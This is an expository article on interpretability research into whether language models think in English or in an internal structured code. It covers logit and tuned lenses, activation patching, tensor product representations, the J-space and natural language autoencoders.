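The researchers preferred the proximity claim, although a model that passes through "flower" on its way from "fleur" to "花" looks as if it were translating through English. They compared the states with the output vectors geometrically and concluded that the middle layers work in a "concept space" that is biased towards English and partly separate from the directions that determine the next token. On their reading, the model never produces an English word and then translates from it.

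The lens alone cannot show whether the shared layer is English, because it returns a word even for a neutral state. The experiment tested one-word answers, so it shows little about how the model handles the grammar of a whole sentence.

### When the dominant language is not English

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, tested ordinary text rather than word lists. They gave Llama 3 the beginnings of 1,000 passages from Chinese Wikipedia and used the lens to compare the probability of the actual next Chinese token with that of the first token of its English translation. The English token was more probable from layer 17 until layer 31, close to the end of the network.

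They also tested models with a different main language. For 10,000 English and Chinese sentences, they estimated how strongly the tokens decoded at each layer belonged to each language.

| Model | Main training language | Language of the middle layers under the lens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, Llama 3 | English | English, even for Chinese text |
| Baichuan 2 | Chinese | Chinese, even for English text |
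| BLOOM | Fairly even mixture | None clearly; often symbols without a clear meaning |

Baichuan 2 behaves as the proximity claim predicts. BLOOM is more informative because it shares states between languages without any one language standing out. The researchers took 5,260 English sentences with professional Chinese translations, measured the cosine similarity between each pair's states at the last token, and subtracted the average similarity of unrelated sentences. In BLOOM, as in the other models, translations had more similar states than unrelated sentences did, most clearly in the middle layers. A model can therefore share meaning across languages without using English as the common form, although models trained with no English would be a cleaner test.

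The hypothesis in the paper's title covers more than human language. Wu and colleagues took the idea of a "semantic hub" from neuroscience, where it means a brain region that combines information from the different senses. They proposed that models have a common space for text, code, arithmetic, images and sound, and that this space can be partly interpreted through the words of the dominant language.

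Some of their examples are hard to explain as translation. When Llama 2 processes a Python list such as "[1.0, 2.0,", the lens gives the word "and" a raised probability in the middle layers, although "and" would be wrong at that point in the program. In LLaVA, a model that takes images as well as text, the nearest token to a patch of plain colour was the English name of that colour up to about 20 percent of the time. A simpler explanation than translation is that LLaVA's state for redness, for example, lies near the output vector for "red".

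The researchers also checked whether the model uses these states by adding the difference between the states for "Good" and "Bad" to Llama 3's states while it continued Spanish and Chinese texts. The English pair changed the continuation's sentiment about as effectively as a Spanish or Chinese pair, with little loss of fluency.

In an arithmetic test, researchers gave the model the start of a sum, such as "4=1+", and added the difference between its vectors for the English words "two" and "three" to its hidden state. They wanted the model to write 2 instead of 3 and then correct the sum by adding "+1". With a strong enough intervention, this worked for more than 90 percent of the sums. English number words clearly influence how the model calculates, but either proximity or translation could explain that influence.

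### Content words and grammar words

If models translated from English, they would have to translate whole sentences, and longer texts let researchers check whether they do. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) had four models write sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, 720 per model. For each word, they checked whether its English equivalent was among the tokens that the logit lens decoded from the hidden states.

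When Llama 3.1 70B continued a French sentence about a boat, the lens returned the English words for "eau" (water), "lac" (lake) and "soleil" (sun) before the model wrote the French ones. It returned no English equivalent for "du" or "le". In general, nouns and verbs often had an English precursor, but in Llama and Aya 23, prepositions and articles rarely did. The total also varied between models, as the figures for Mandarin show:

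| Model | Languages in training, as the paper counts them | Mandarin words with an English precursor |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 1 | 71% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 5 | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8 | 55% |
| Aya 23 35B | 23 | 41% |

Models with more training languages relied less on English. But Aya is also the only one of the four that the paper lists as trained on Mandarin, so the table can't be used to separate the effect of broad multilingual training from the effect of training on Mandarin.

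The missing grammar words are evidence against translation from English. In the Dutch example, the lens showed no "and" before "en", the Dutch word for "and". The French example is weaker evidence because "du" has no single English equivalent, so a translating model might well skip it.

Schut and colleagues nevertheless concluded that models choose meanings in a space close to English, and they disputed the idea of a universal concept space. Their main argument comes from steering. They computed topic vectors for 72 target words, such as "animal", from sentences in each of five languages. They then added a topic vector and a vector for the output language to the model's states, and counted a success if the model wrote a coherent sentence containing the target word. English topic vectors worked best, even better than those computed in the output language. They argued that vectors from every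 language should work equally well if the space were universal.

This argument has a gap, because a steering vector is only an estimate from a small number of sentences. A model that has read far more English than Dutch may have less noisy states for English sentences, so the English estimate would be better even if both vectors estimate the same neutral concept. The vectors for one concept were fairly similar across languages, with an added language-specific part. That fits a shared concept plus a language component about as well as it fits a concept space made of English.

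### One hidden state, three languages

Much of the evidence so far depends on the logit lens, and other methods can assign the same state to a different language. A small example shows how. Take a model whose hidden states have only two numbers and whose vocabulary has only two words. Let the unembedding have the rows

$$u_{\text{flower}} = (2,\,0), \qquad u_{\text{fleur}} = (1,\,1).$$

Suppose states from English text cluster around $(4,-1)$ and states from French text around $(2,3)$. Partway through the network, a French prompt produces the state $h = (3,2)$.

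*Logit lens.* Leaving out the rescaling step, the scores are

$$u_{\text{flower}}\cdot h = 2\cdot 3 + 0\cdot 2 = 6, \qquad u_{\text{fleur}}\cdot h = 1\cdot 3 + 1\cdot 2 = 5.$$

The softmax turns these into 73 percent for "flower" and 27 percent for "fleur", so the state reads as English.

*Nearest cluster.* The distances from $h$ to the two cluster centres are

$$d_{\text{English}} = \sqrt{(3-4)^2 + (2+1)^2} \approx 3.2, \qquad d_{\text{French}} = \sqrt{(3-2)^2 + (2-3)^2} \approx 1.4.$$

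The state is more than twice as far from the English centre, so it reads as French.

Suppose the later layers usually add $(-1,1)$ to a state at this layer, and the tuned lens has learned this correction. It moves $h$ to $(2,3)$, where "flower" scores 4 and "fleur" scores 5. This gives "fleur" a probability of 73 percent, so the state is decoded as French again.

These calculations are all correct. The logit lens and the clusters both classify the typical states $(4,-1)$ as English and $(2,3)$ as French, but they give different results for $h$ because they place the border between the languages differently. The logit lens shows which word the state would produce if the model stopped there, and the clusters show which kind of text usually produces such states, but neither shows what language the model is "thinking" in.

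Bayazit and colleagues traced this kind of disagreement across up to 12 real models and 27 languages. For the clusters, they took states from at most 100 prompts per language at each layer and fitted a Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution, to each language's states. This let them compute the probability that a new state belonged to each language's cluster. For the two lenses, they generated short continuations from the intermediate states and used a separate program to identify the language.

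On exam-style questions in ten languages, none of them English, the logit lens assigned much more probability to English than the tuned lens and the clusters did, both of which favoured the language of the question. The gap between the logit lens and the clusters was widest in models with moderate multilingual ability. In Llama 3.1, for instance, the logit lens showed a strong English component in the third quarter of the layers, where the clusters already favoured the language of the question.

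Training also affects how much English appears inside a model. Researchers had three models translate words between nine languages other than English, and used the logit lens to add up the probability of every token that could begin the right answer in each language. Llama 2 7B often gave the English answer a high probability. The effect was weaker in Aya 23 8B and weaker still in Apertus 8B, an open model built for many languages, where the target language became more probable than English at an earlier layer. The models with a weaker effect scored higher on a multilingual exam, with 27.7 percent for Llama, 40.1 for Aya and 53.1 for Apertus.

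The clusters do not produce such a neat ranking. When they assigned a state to a language other than the prompt's, that language was sometimes English for Llama 2 and almost never English for Apertus. Aya showed a marked but temporary rise in English. The clusters and the decoded text agreed little throughout the training of Apertus and OLMo 2, the two models with available checkpoints. Post-training did not shift the readings much towards English.

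Bayazit and colleagues concluded that the methods measure different aspects of multilingual processing, and that "the choice of probe is itself part of the claim". They don't say which method is right, since nobody has an independent record of a model's internal language to check against. Each method does have a predictable bias, however:

| Method | Compares the state with | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|
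| Logit lens | The output vectors of tokens | The language whose output vectors lie nearest, often the main training language |
| Tuned lens | The model's own final prediction | The output language |
| Clusters | States from text in known languages | The input language |

A hidden state in the French cluster is only weak evidence against the claim that the model translates a French prompt into English. The prompt may leave traces of French in the state even if the model has also produced an English version of the content, and those traces could be enough to place the state in the French cluster.

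### A signal for English before the content

Changing the states and watching the output avoids some of these problems. Shenbin Qian and Yves Scherrer of the University of Oslo did this in *Language Defaults Before Content*. They looked for passages that a model translates well between one pair of languages but poorly between another, such as well from Hindi into English but poorly from Kashmiri into Chinese. They then copied the state at the last position of the successful prompt into the failing one, one layer at a time. Their main model was the base version of Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers.

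If such a patch improves the translation, it may have supplied the content of the passage, or only a signal such as "write English". The researchers separated these possibilities with four kinds of donor:

- *Matched:* the state from the successful translation of the same passage.
- *Shuffled:* the state from the successful translation of a different passage.
- *Mean:* the average of all the successful states, rescaled to a normal length.
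- *Mean difference:* the average successful state minus the average failing one, added to the existing state instead of replacing it.

Only the matched donor comes specifically from the right passage. For the six pairs in which the successful direction led into English, they compared the output with a correct English translation using chrF++, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap in characters and words. The table gives the gain over the unpatched run:

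| Donor | Layer 15 | Layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | 8.0 | 28.5 |
| Shuffled | 7.8 | 28.5 |
| Mean | 5.8 | 31.8 |
| Mean difference | 6.7 | 29.4 |

At layer 16, which passage the donor came from made no measurable difference. The patch made the model write English, and the model could still get the content from the rest of the prompt. At the most effective layer, between 68 and 94 percent of the outputs were in English, depending on the pair.

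The content became transferable one layer later, at layer 17. The researchers tested this on seven pairs in which both directions had the same target language, so a patch could improve only the content. At layer 17, the matched donor raised the score by 1.79 points and the shuffled donor lowered it by 2.35. At layer 16, the two differed by only 0.43 points.

The result was clearer on Belebele, a multiple-choice reading test in many languages. The researchers copied states from languages in which the model had answered correctly into languages in which it had failed. With the matched donor, accuracy rose from 22 percent at layer 16 to 71 percent at layer 17. The shuffled and mean donors never exceeded 26 and 24 percent, respectively, about what guessing would give. Because the answers are letters, this test confirms where the content appears but can't show the output language.

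Another test supports the same boundary. The researchers used an SAE to remove the features specific to each passage from the matched state. At layer 16, this improved the translation by 4.60 points, because these features only interfered with it. At layer 17, it worsened the translation by 3.58 points, and at layer 28 by 18.48 points.

Target languages other than English mostly became transferable only at layers 22 to 24, and often not very well. At best, patching switched the output from Khmer to Chinese in 44 percent of cases, from Norwegian Nynorsk to Swedish in 12 percent, and from Ukrainian to Russian in 8 percent. The same order of stages appeared in two other models:

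| | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 34 | 32 | 32 |
| English takes effect | 16 | 18 | 13 |
| Content takes effect | 17 | 19 | 14 |
| Specific target language | 24 | 28 | 24 |

The first two stages are harder to separate in Llama, because the switch to English built up over layers 10 to 13 and the matched donor already had a slight advantage at layer 13.

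Qian and Scherrer's patching results show that a request for English takes effect at layer 16, much earlier than a request for Russian. They don't show that the model defaults to English without such a request, which is how Qian and Scherrer describe the first stage. In the six English pairs, every donor state came from a prompt that ended with "English:", so the model had been told to write English. If every prompt already contained the same English signal at layer 16, copying it from one prompt to another would change nothing.

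The logit lens gives more direct evidence for a default language. When Gemma translated from English into Nynorsk, the probability of English function words rose from 0.012 at layer 16 to 0.47 at layer 22, then fell to 0.03 by layer 33. The model seems to approach English before it settles on Nynorsk, though the source text was in English, which may have contributed to the rise. The paper also groups other well-resourced languages in Latin script with English in the early stage, so English may be only the most prominent member of a favoured group.

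### A direction that the feature dictionary misses

The mean-difference donor adds the same vector to every state, and this was enough to switch the output to English. The signal for English at this position therefore behaves like a single direction. Qian and Scherrer tried to build that direction from SAE features, using a dictionary that reconstructs Gemma's states with 90 to 96 percent accuracy.

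The best combination of the 50 top-ranked features captured 80 percent of the direction's variance at layer 13, but only 48 percent at layer 15 and 54 percent at layer 16. The figure rose back to 76 percent at layer 17. The features thus describe the direction worst in the layers where English takes effect. Using 100 features instead of 50 raised the figure for layer 15 only to 54 percent.

That fits the failed search for a small set of features that switches the output language. Removing features for the old target language, adding features for English, or doing both produced English outputs only 0 to 5 percent of the time. The matched, mean and mean-difference donors produced English outputs 76 to 97 percent of the time at the layer where the switch begins.

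Closely related languages showed the opposite result. At layers 24 and 25, 50 features captured 91 to 95 percent of the direction that separates Nynorsk from Swedish or Ukrainian from Russian. Yet changing those features, or even copying the whole state, hardly ever switched the language. Other positions in the text, which the experiment did not change, may determine the language.

The result doesn't prove that no feature for the English signal exists, because a different dictionary might contain one. The replications add little, because the Qwen dictionary reconstructed the states with only 45 to 73 percent accuracy, and the Llama dictionary was too poor for the researchers to run the test. Still, the Gemma result is a reason for caution about studies that measure sharing by feature overlap, since a signal that changes the language of nearly every output can be almost invisible in the list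 of active features.

### How well the three claims hold up

Translation into English has the least support. The missing "and" and the mixed readings from BLOOM count against it, as does evidence on grammar. Brinkmann and colleagues found a feature that helps to identify gender in all 15 of their languages that mark it. English nouns have no grammatical gender, so an English version of a French sentence would lose most of this information.

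It is harder to rule out the weaker claim that models trained mostly on English choose nouns and verbs in English and build the rest of the sentence in the output language. Researchers could test this with pairs such as the French verbs "savoir" and "connaître", which both translate as "know". If the middle layers represent the two verbs differently, the hidden state there contains more than an English word.

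Proximity to English is the best supported of the three claims, if it means proximity to the output vectors of English words. It holds for Llama 2 and Llama 3, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's shared features also had stronger direct links to English output words than to those in other languages. But the effect depends on training. It is weaker in models trained on more languages, and in Baichuan 2 the nearest language is Chinese.

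For the default claim, the evidence is good that English takes effect earlier and more easily than most other languages, and weaker that models head for English without being asked. An experiment by Schut and colleagues comes closest to testing the second part. They mixed the states from two versions of the same factual question, such as the capital of Canada in English and in Dutch:

$$h_{\text{mix}} = \alpha\, h_{\text{Dutch}} + (1-\alpha)\, h_{\text{English}}.$$

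As with the averaged states of Dumas and colleagues, if the model represents fact and language separately, mixing should blend the languages and leave the fact intact. The models did keep giving the right city about as often as their accuracies in the two languages would suggest, but they tended to answer in English.

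## Whether the internal states form a language

Even if all of a model's languages share a code that isn't English, that code could be just a list of active concepts. Such a list might contain DOG, BITE and MAN without specifying who bit whom. Calling the code a language implies that it also represents how the concepts relate.

### Parts, roles and rules

In his 1975 theory of the language of thought, Fodor argued that thoughts are structured like sentences. They are made of symbols that recur across thoughts, so the thought that the dog bit the man and the thought that the dog is asleep contain the same symbol for the dog. Each symbol has a role, such as biter or victim, and rules determine what a combination means from its symbols and their roles. The same three symbols can therefore make both the thought that the dog bit the man and the thought that the man bit the dog.

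In 1988 Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn turned this into an argument about neural networks. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. We should expect this if thoughts have parts and roles, but otherwise it looks like a coincidence. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that a neural network could match this ability only by implementing a system of symbols.

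A list of active concepts has reusable parts but no roles. If a hidden state is simply the sum of its concept vectors, two sentences with opposite meanings get the same state:

$$e(\text{cats}) + e(\text{chase}) + e(\text{dogs}) = e(\text{dogs}) + e(\text{chase}) + e(\text{cats}).$$

A model could avoid this by having one feature for "cats as subject" and another for "cats as object". The sentences would then differ, but the model would lose the reusable parts, since the two features need not have anything in common. With 10,000 nouns and 20 roles, it would also have to learn 200,000 features, each one separately.

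### Binding a word to its role

In 1987, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed a more efficient solution called the tensor product representation. It represents each word with a vector, called a filler, and each role with another vector. Multiplying every number in the filler by every number in the role vector binds the two and produces a grid of numbers. Adding the grids for all the pairs gives the representation of the sentence.

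Here is an example with vectors of length two. It leaves out the verb, which is the same in both sentences.

$$f_{\text{cats}} = (2,1), \quad f_{\text{dogs}} = (0,3), \quad r_{\text{subject}} = (1,0), \quad r_{\text{object}} = (1,1).$$

For "cats chase dogs", the sum is

$$f_{\text{cats}} \otimes r_{\text{subject}} + f_{\text{dogs}} \otimes r_{\text{object}} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 3 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 4 & 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

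For "dogs chase cats", it is

$$f_{\text{dogs}} \otimes r_{\text{subject}} + f_{\text{cats}} \otimes r_{\text{object}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 3 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 4 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The same four vectors have produced two different grids. We can also get the words back out. The vector $u = (1,-1)$ gives 1 when multiplied by the subject role and 0 when multiplied by the object role, so it cancels the object and leaves the subject:

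$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 4 & 3 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = f_{\text{cats}}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 4 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix} = f_{\text{dogs}}.$$

This unbinding is exact as long as no role vector is a combination of the others.

### Replacing a model's states with a formula

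Nobody designed language models to work this way. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether training leads them to such states anyway. Their hypothesis is that a hidden state $h$ approximately follows the formula

$$h \approx W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b,$$

where $W$ and $b$ stretch, rotate and shift the grid into a vector of the right length. The formula describes the finished states. It doesn't imply that the model computes tensor products to make them.

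The formula is restrictive enough to fail. With roles for first, second and third place, for example, changing the first letter of a list from Q to V must always add the same vector to the state, whatever letters follow. The test has four steps:

1. Choose the fillers and roles, for example letters and their places in a list.
2. Train the vectors $f_i$ and $r_i$, together with $W$ and $b$, to bring the formula's output as close as possible to the model's real states.
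3. Throw away the real states and put the formula's output in their place.
4. Count how often the model still gives the right answer.

The researchers began with small networks that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of up to six letters, using four network designs for each task. When each letter's role recorded its distance from both ends of the list, average accuracy with the substituted states was above 0.99 in eleven of the twelve combinations of task and design, and 0.973 in the other. Giving all letters the same role, which turns the formula into a plain list of active concepts, worked poorly on these tasks. It worked well for networks that sorted letters alphabetically, where the original order is irrelevant, so the method doesn't find structure everywhere.

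McCoy and colleagues next studied seven large language models, including Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20b. They looked at the state at the full stop, the first position that can contain information about the whole sentence. They trained a separate network to reconstruct the sentence from that state, then gave the network the formula's output instead. It reconstructed simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet" perfectly from either input.

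Results from sentences with more varied grammar give less support to the idea of an inner language. Roles based on word order fitted the models' internal states much better than roles based on grammatical function, so at the full stop these models seem to keep mainly a record of each word's position. This record has parts and roles, but a role such as "seventh word" is little help in working out who did what. The experiment also can't show that the models use the record, because a separate network read it.

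A larger experiment on GPT-OSS deals with both problems. The researchers replaced the states at every layer and every input token, except for wording that never changed. GPT-OSS then had to finish the task from the substituted states. The six tasks were arithmetic, logical syllogisms, predicting what a short Python program returns, and rewriting English sentences in the passive, in the present tense, or as questions.

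This time, roles specific to the task, such as "adjective describing the object", worked better than word order. Each token's state also had to contain role–filler pairs for all preceding tokens, not just its own. With these roles, accuracy stayed within 2.36 percentage points of GPT-OSS's own on every task.

These results don't rule out a separate unit for each combination, such as "cats as subject". To test for that, McCoy and colleagues left some combinations out of the formula's training data. The data never had the letter C in third place, for instance, although it had C in other places and other letters in third place. If the network has a separate unit for each combination, the formula can't predict the missing ones and can do no better than matching the leftover letters to the gaps at random. With three unseen combinations, a random match is right one time in six. The formula did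 better than chance for almost all the networks and tasks. The exceptions were the standard transformers that interleaved letters and, among the large-model tests, GPT-OSS's arithmetic.

### Moving a word into another role

If the formula is right, a researcher should be able to rearrange a sentence inside the model. To move "polite" in "The economists stopped the polite tourists", one subtracts the word in its old role and adds it in the new one:

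$$h' = h - W(f_{\text{polite}} \otimes r_{\text{object adjective}}) + W(f_{\text{polite}} \otimes r_{\text{subject adjective}}).$$

GPT-OSS should then behave as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Activation patching would need a state from a run on that second sentence, but this edit comes from the formula alone. McCoy and colleagues made 31 types of edit, with an average success rate of 90.3 percent. Some examples:

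| Edit | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Replace one number in a sum with another | 97.8% |
| Swap the positions of two numbers | 97.8% |
| Move a letter from one Python list to another | 95.0% |
| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | 98.0% |
| Move a prepositional phrase in the same way | 89.2% |
| Move a relative clause in the same way | 95.8% |

Moving a relative clause is the most demanding of these, because it involves many words and can require a verb in the output to change from singular to plural. In further tests, edits that followed the sentence's structure worked well, while edits that followed only word order mostly failed.

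Editing the state at a word was nearly enough to replace it with another word. Changing a word's role was substantially less successful unless the researchers also edited the states of other words. So in GPT-OSS, a word's identity is represented fairly locally, while its role is spread over the rest of the sentence.

This is the best evidence so far that a model's states have the structure of a language, though McCoy and colleagues describe the structure as approximate. They favour Smolensky's view that neural networks are close to symbol systems but not fully symbolic, since a true symbol system would respond correctly to every edit. In the full-stop experiment, the separate network reconstructed 71 percent of the more complex sentences from GPT-OSS's middle-layer states, but 96 percent from the formula's output, even though it had trained only on the real states. The researchers infer that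 the real states are a noisy version of the pattern in the formula's output.

The failed edits are weaker evidence for this view. The researchers chose the roles, so some edits may have failed because GPT-OSS uses slightly different roles, not because it is imprecise.

The tests also cover little of what a model does. The sentences came from templates with small vocabularies, the tasks have a structure researchers already know, and researchers ran the full substitution only on GPT-OSS. All the sentences were in English, so we don't know whether "subject" has the same role vector in a German prompt.

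Fodor and Pylyshyn might also object that neural networks often handle new combinations badly. McCoy and colleagues mention a study in which networks trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as a subject often made errors when it was an object. They suggest that a network may develop orderly states only for combinations that appeared in its training. A system with a full language of thought could handle the new combination without being trained on it.

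### One structure behind several methods

A companion paper asks what else would follow if the formula were right. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, show that several familiar findings can be derived from it. One is that hidden states support analogies such as

$$\langle 2\;1\;7\rangle - \langle 3\;1\;0\rangle + \langle 3\;5\;0\rangle \approx \langle 2\;5\;7\rangle,$$

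where each bracket stands for a network's state after reading three digits. The second and third states differ only in the middle digit, so everything else cancels, and what remains is the change from 1 to 5 in second place. Adding that to the first state changes its middle digit too. Linear probes follow in a similar way. A probe that finds the subject of a sentence does the same job as the vector $u$ in the example with cats and dogs.

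Analogies and probes built directly from the fitted formula performed about as well as the usual versions, and the paper reports similar results for SAEs and activation patching. If a probe, an SAE and a patching experiment all succeed on the same model, they may be detecting the same underlying structure, so their success doesn't amount to three independent confirmations.

It also means that a list of SAE features can be compatible with a code that has roles, since the list could be a partial view of that code. However, deriving these methods from the formula doesn't prove the formula, because other structures might predict the same results.

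The formula's fit is another reason for caution. For small networks that copied or reversed digits, the formula explained about 94 percent of the variation in the states, and the networks gave the right output 99.97 percent of the time when run on the states it predicted. For the language models, on sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", Zhang and McCoy report only that it explained more than 60 percent. A sizeable part of the variation may therefore follow some other pattern, even in simple sentences that differ in just three words.

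### Which words a state is ready to produce

The formula requires researchers to guess the parts and roles in advance. Another approach is to find which words a state would lead the model to output. The logit lens does this crudely, by treating a middle-layer state as if it were the final one. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), from Anthropic, introduced a more careful version called the Jacobian lens.

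A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. Each entry gives how much one number in the model's final hidden state changes when someone slightly nudges one number in an earlier state. The researchers computed these tables for a thousand texts and averaged them:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],$$

where $t$ is the position of the nudge and $t'$ is the same position or a later one. They then put the average in place of all the remaining layers and applied the unembedding as usual:

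$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

If $J_\ell$ leaves the state unchanged, this is the logit lens. The averaging matters because a state may push the model towards a word in one text for reasons specific to that text. Averaging across texts leaves a general tendency to produce the word, now or later.

For example, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, the lens returned "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, this kind of swap produced the matching new answer 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 percent in Haiku 4.5.

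They also asked the model for the opposite of "small" in Chinese. The lens returned "big" and "bigger" in English alongside the Chinese answer. When they swapped the directions for those English words with the ones for "long" and "longer", the model answered with the Chinese word for "long", so here the directions tied to English words did affect what the model wrote in Chinese.

Every token in the vocabulary has one such direction. Gurnee and colleagues use the name J-space for everything that can be made by adding together a few of these directions, usually 25 at most. The part of the hidden states that lies in the J-space never accounts for more than 10 percent of their variance, a measure of how much the states differ from one another.

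The J-space is still important. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 had to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. The researchers split the vector for each concept into the part inside the J-space, typically 6 to 7 percent of its variance, and the rest. When they swapped the small part for that of another concept, the new item was among the model's five most likely answers 59 percent of the time. Swapping the large part at the same strength had this effect only 5 percent of the time.

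The J-space can also be used to test for reusable parts. The researchers replaced the direction for "France" with the one for "China" and asked about the capital, the language and the continent. If several mechanisms use the same symbol, all the answers should change together, as they did here. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, the swap gave the expected answer 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Either Sonnet 4.5 handles small numbers outside the J-space, or it doesn't calculate with the same direction it uses for saying "three".

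### What survives without the J-space

To see what depends on the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active directions at every position across a band of layers. They left in place the directions for words the model was about to output, so that the removal would disrupt its reasoning and not its next word.

| Little or no loss, even with the widest band | Sonnet 4.5 did worse than the smaller, intact Haiku 4.5 |
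|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions | Questions that need two steps |
| Finding an answer in a given passage | Trivia without answer options |
| Judging whether a review is positive | Analogies and ciphers |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | Translation, summaries and sonnets |

After the researchers removed directions in the J-space, the model still wrote fluently and could identify bad grammar. Most of the information it uses for English grammar must therefore lie outside the J-space, or at least outside the removed directions. But an inner code could have different rules from English.

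In a narrower experiment, the model read a Spanish passage while the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked which language the passage was in, it answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote in good Spanish. The model seems to represent the language of the text in more than one place and to use only the J-space representation for answering questions. Finding "Spanish" in the J-space therefore doesn't show that it controls the language the model writes in.

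### A vocabulary without a visible grammar

The lens has two built-in limits that matter for the question of language. The first is that each direction belongs to a single token. For example, "prompt injection", which means hiding instructions in a text that a model will read, appears as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to put them together. A concept with no short name may not show up. The paper describes ways to derive directions for longer phrases but presents them as needing improvement.

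The other limit is more serious here because the lens returns only a list of active concepts, which is not enough for a language under Fodor's theory. A readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three concepts are related. So far, the J-space is evidence for a vocabulary but not for a grammar. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this and think it plausible that the model arranges these concepts by roles or "some richer grammar" that the lens can't detect.

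In a commentary invited by Anthropic, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) go somewhat further. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache are neuroscientists who helped develop the theory of a global workspace in the brain, a limited store whose contents are available to many mental processes at once. They note that the lens scores are "spiky", with a few tokens far ahead of the rest. A continuous system that imitates discrete symbols should produce this pattern, which they connect with their own proposal that humans have a "quasi-symbolic language of thought".

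A later experiment in the paper fits that reading. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", ending in a blend of two country names. In the early layers, the internal state changed smoothly with the proportions of the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the network, it jumped to one country or the other. This is evidence for discrete units, but an unordered list could also be made of them.

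The J-space also holds less than the count of 25 directions suggests. When Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present in the J-space at any comma, and only one or two in any single layer. As Dehaene and colleagues note, many of the 25 may be facets of one idea. The open models that McCoy and colleagues studied kept enough information at the full stop to reconstruct whole sentences in order. If Claude does the same, most of that information, including the roles of the words, must be in the part of the state outside the J-space.

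In the same collection, Patrick Butlin and three co-authors doubt that the J-space is a workspace in the full sense. In the brain theory, a workspace connects specialized modules that otherwise work separately, and the J-space paper doesn't show that Claude has such modules. Their objection concerns how to describe the experiments on swapped concepts and doesn't challenge the results. The word "language" raises a similar problem, because it also implies more than the experiments have shown.

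### Describing a state in full sentences

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, from May 2026, go beyond single tokens and produce running text. Where an SAE rebuilds a hidden state from a list of features, a natural language autoencoder rebuilds it from a written description:

$$h \;\longrightarrow\; \text{description} \;\longrightarrow\; \hat{h}.$$

One part of the system writes a description of the hidden state $h$, and another part, which sees only that text, tries to rebuild the state as $\hat{h}$. Training rewards the system for bringing $\hat{h}$ close to $h$. The method is attractive because it doesn't require knowing the correct description in advance, which nobody does for hidden states.

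It is also the weakness. Gurnee and colleagues say that methods of this kind can express relationships that their lens can't, but require more resources and may produce details that have no basis in the state. Suppose a state contains the information that a doctor is in Vienna, and the description adds that the year is 1910. If the date hardly affects the rebuilt state, training does little to remove it. A good reconstruction is therefore evidence for the description as a whole, but not for each detail.

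Even the grammar of the description could be invented. A state might contain only DOCTOR, TREAT and PATIENT, with nothing to indicate who treated whom. A system that writes fluent English has to put the words in some order, and it will presumably write that the doctor treated the patient. The description would then have a subject and an object that the state lacked. A fairer test would use sentences with unlikely roles, such as "the patient treated the doctor", and check whether the description preserves those roles.

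Even a perfect description of an internal state would not show that the state was in a language. For the imaginary model that gives every complete thought a serial number, a long enough dictionary could translate each number into an accurate English sentence, but all the grammar would be in the dictionary. People can likewise describe a chess position or a weather map in sentences, but that doesn't make either one a language.

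The inference is stronger if changes to the translation correspond to changes in the state. If swapping subject and object in the description changed the rebuilt state in the same way, whatever the nouns, and the model then acted on the new meaning, that would be evidence of roles in the code itself. The edits to GPT-OSS come close to this test without translating the state into sentences.

### Neuralese and private shorthand

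Neuralese, another idea whose name suggests a secret language of machines, means reasoning in vectors that the system feeds back into the model. An ordinary language model does this only to a limited extent. Attention lets later positions use hidden states from earlier ones, but always from lower layers, so a result from the last layer can return to the first only as a token.

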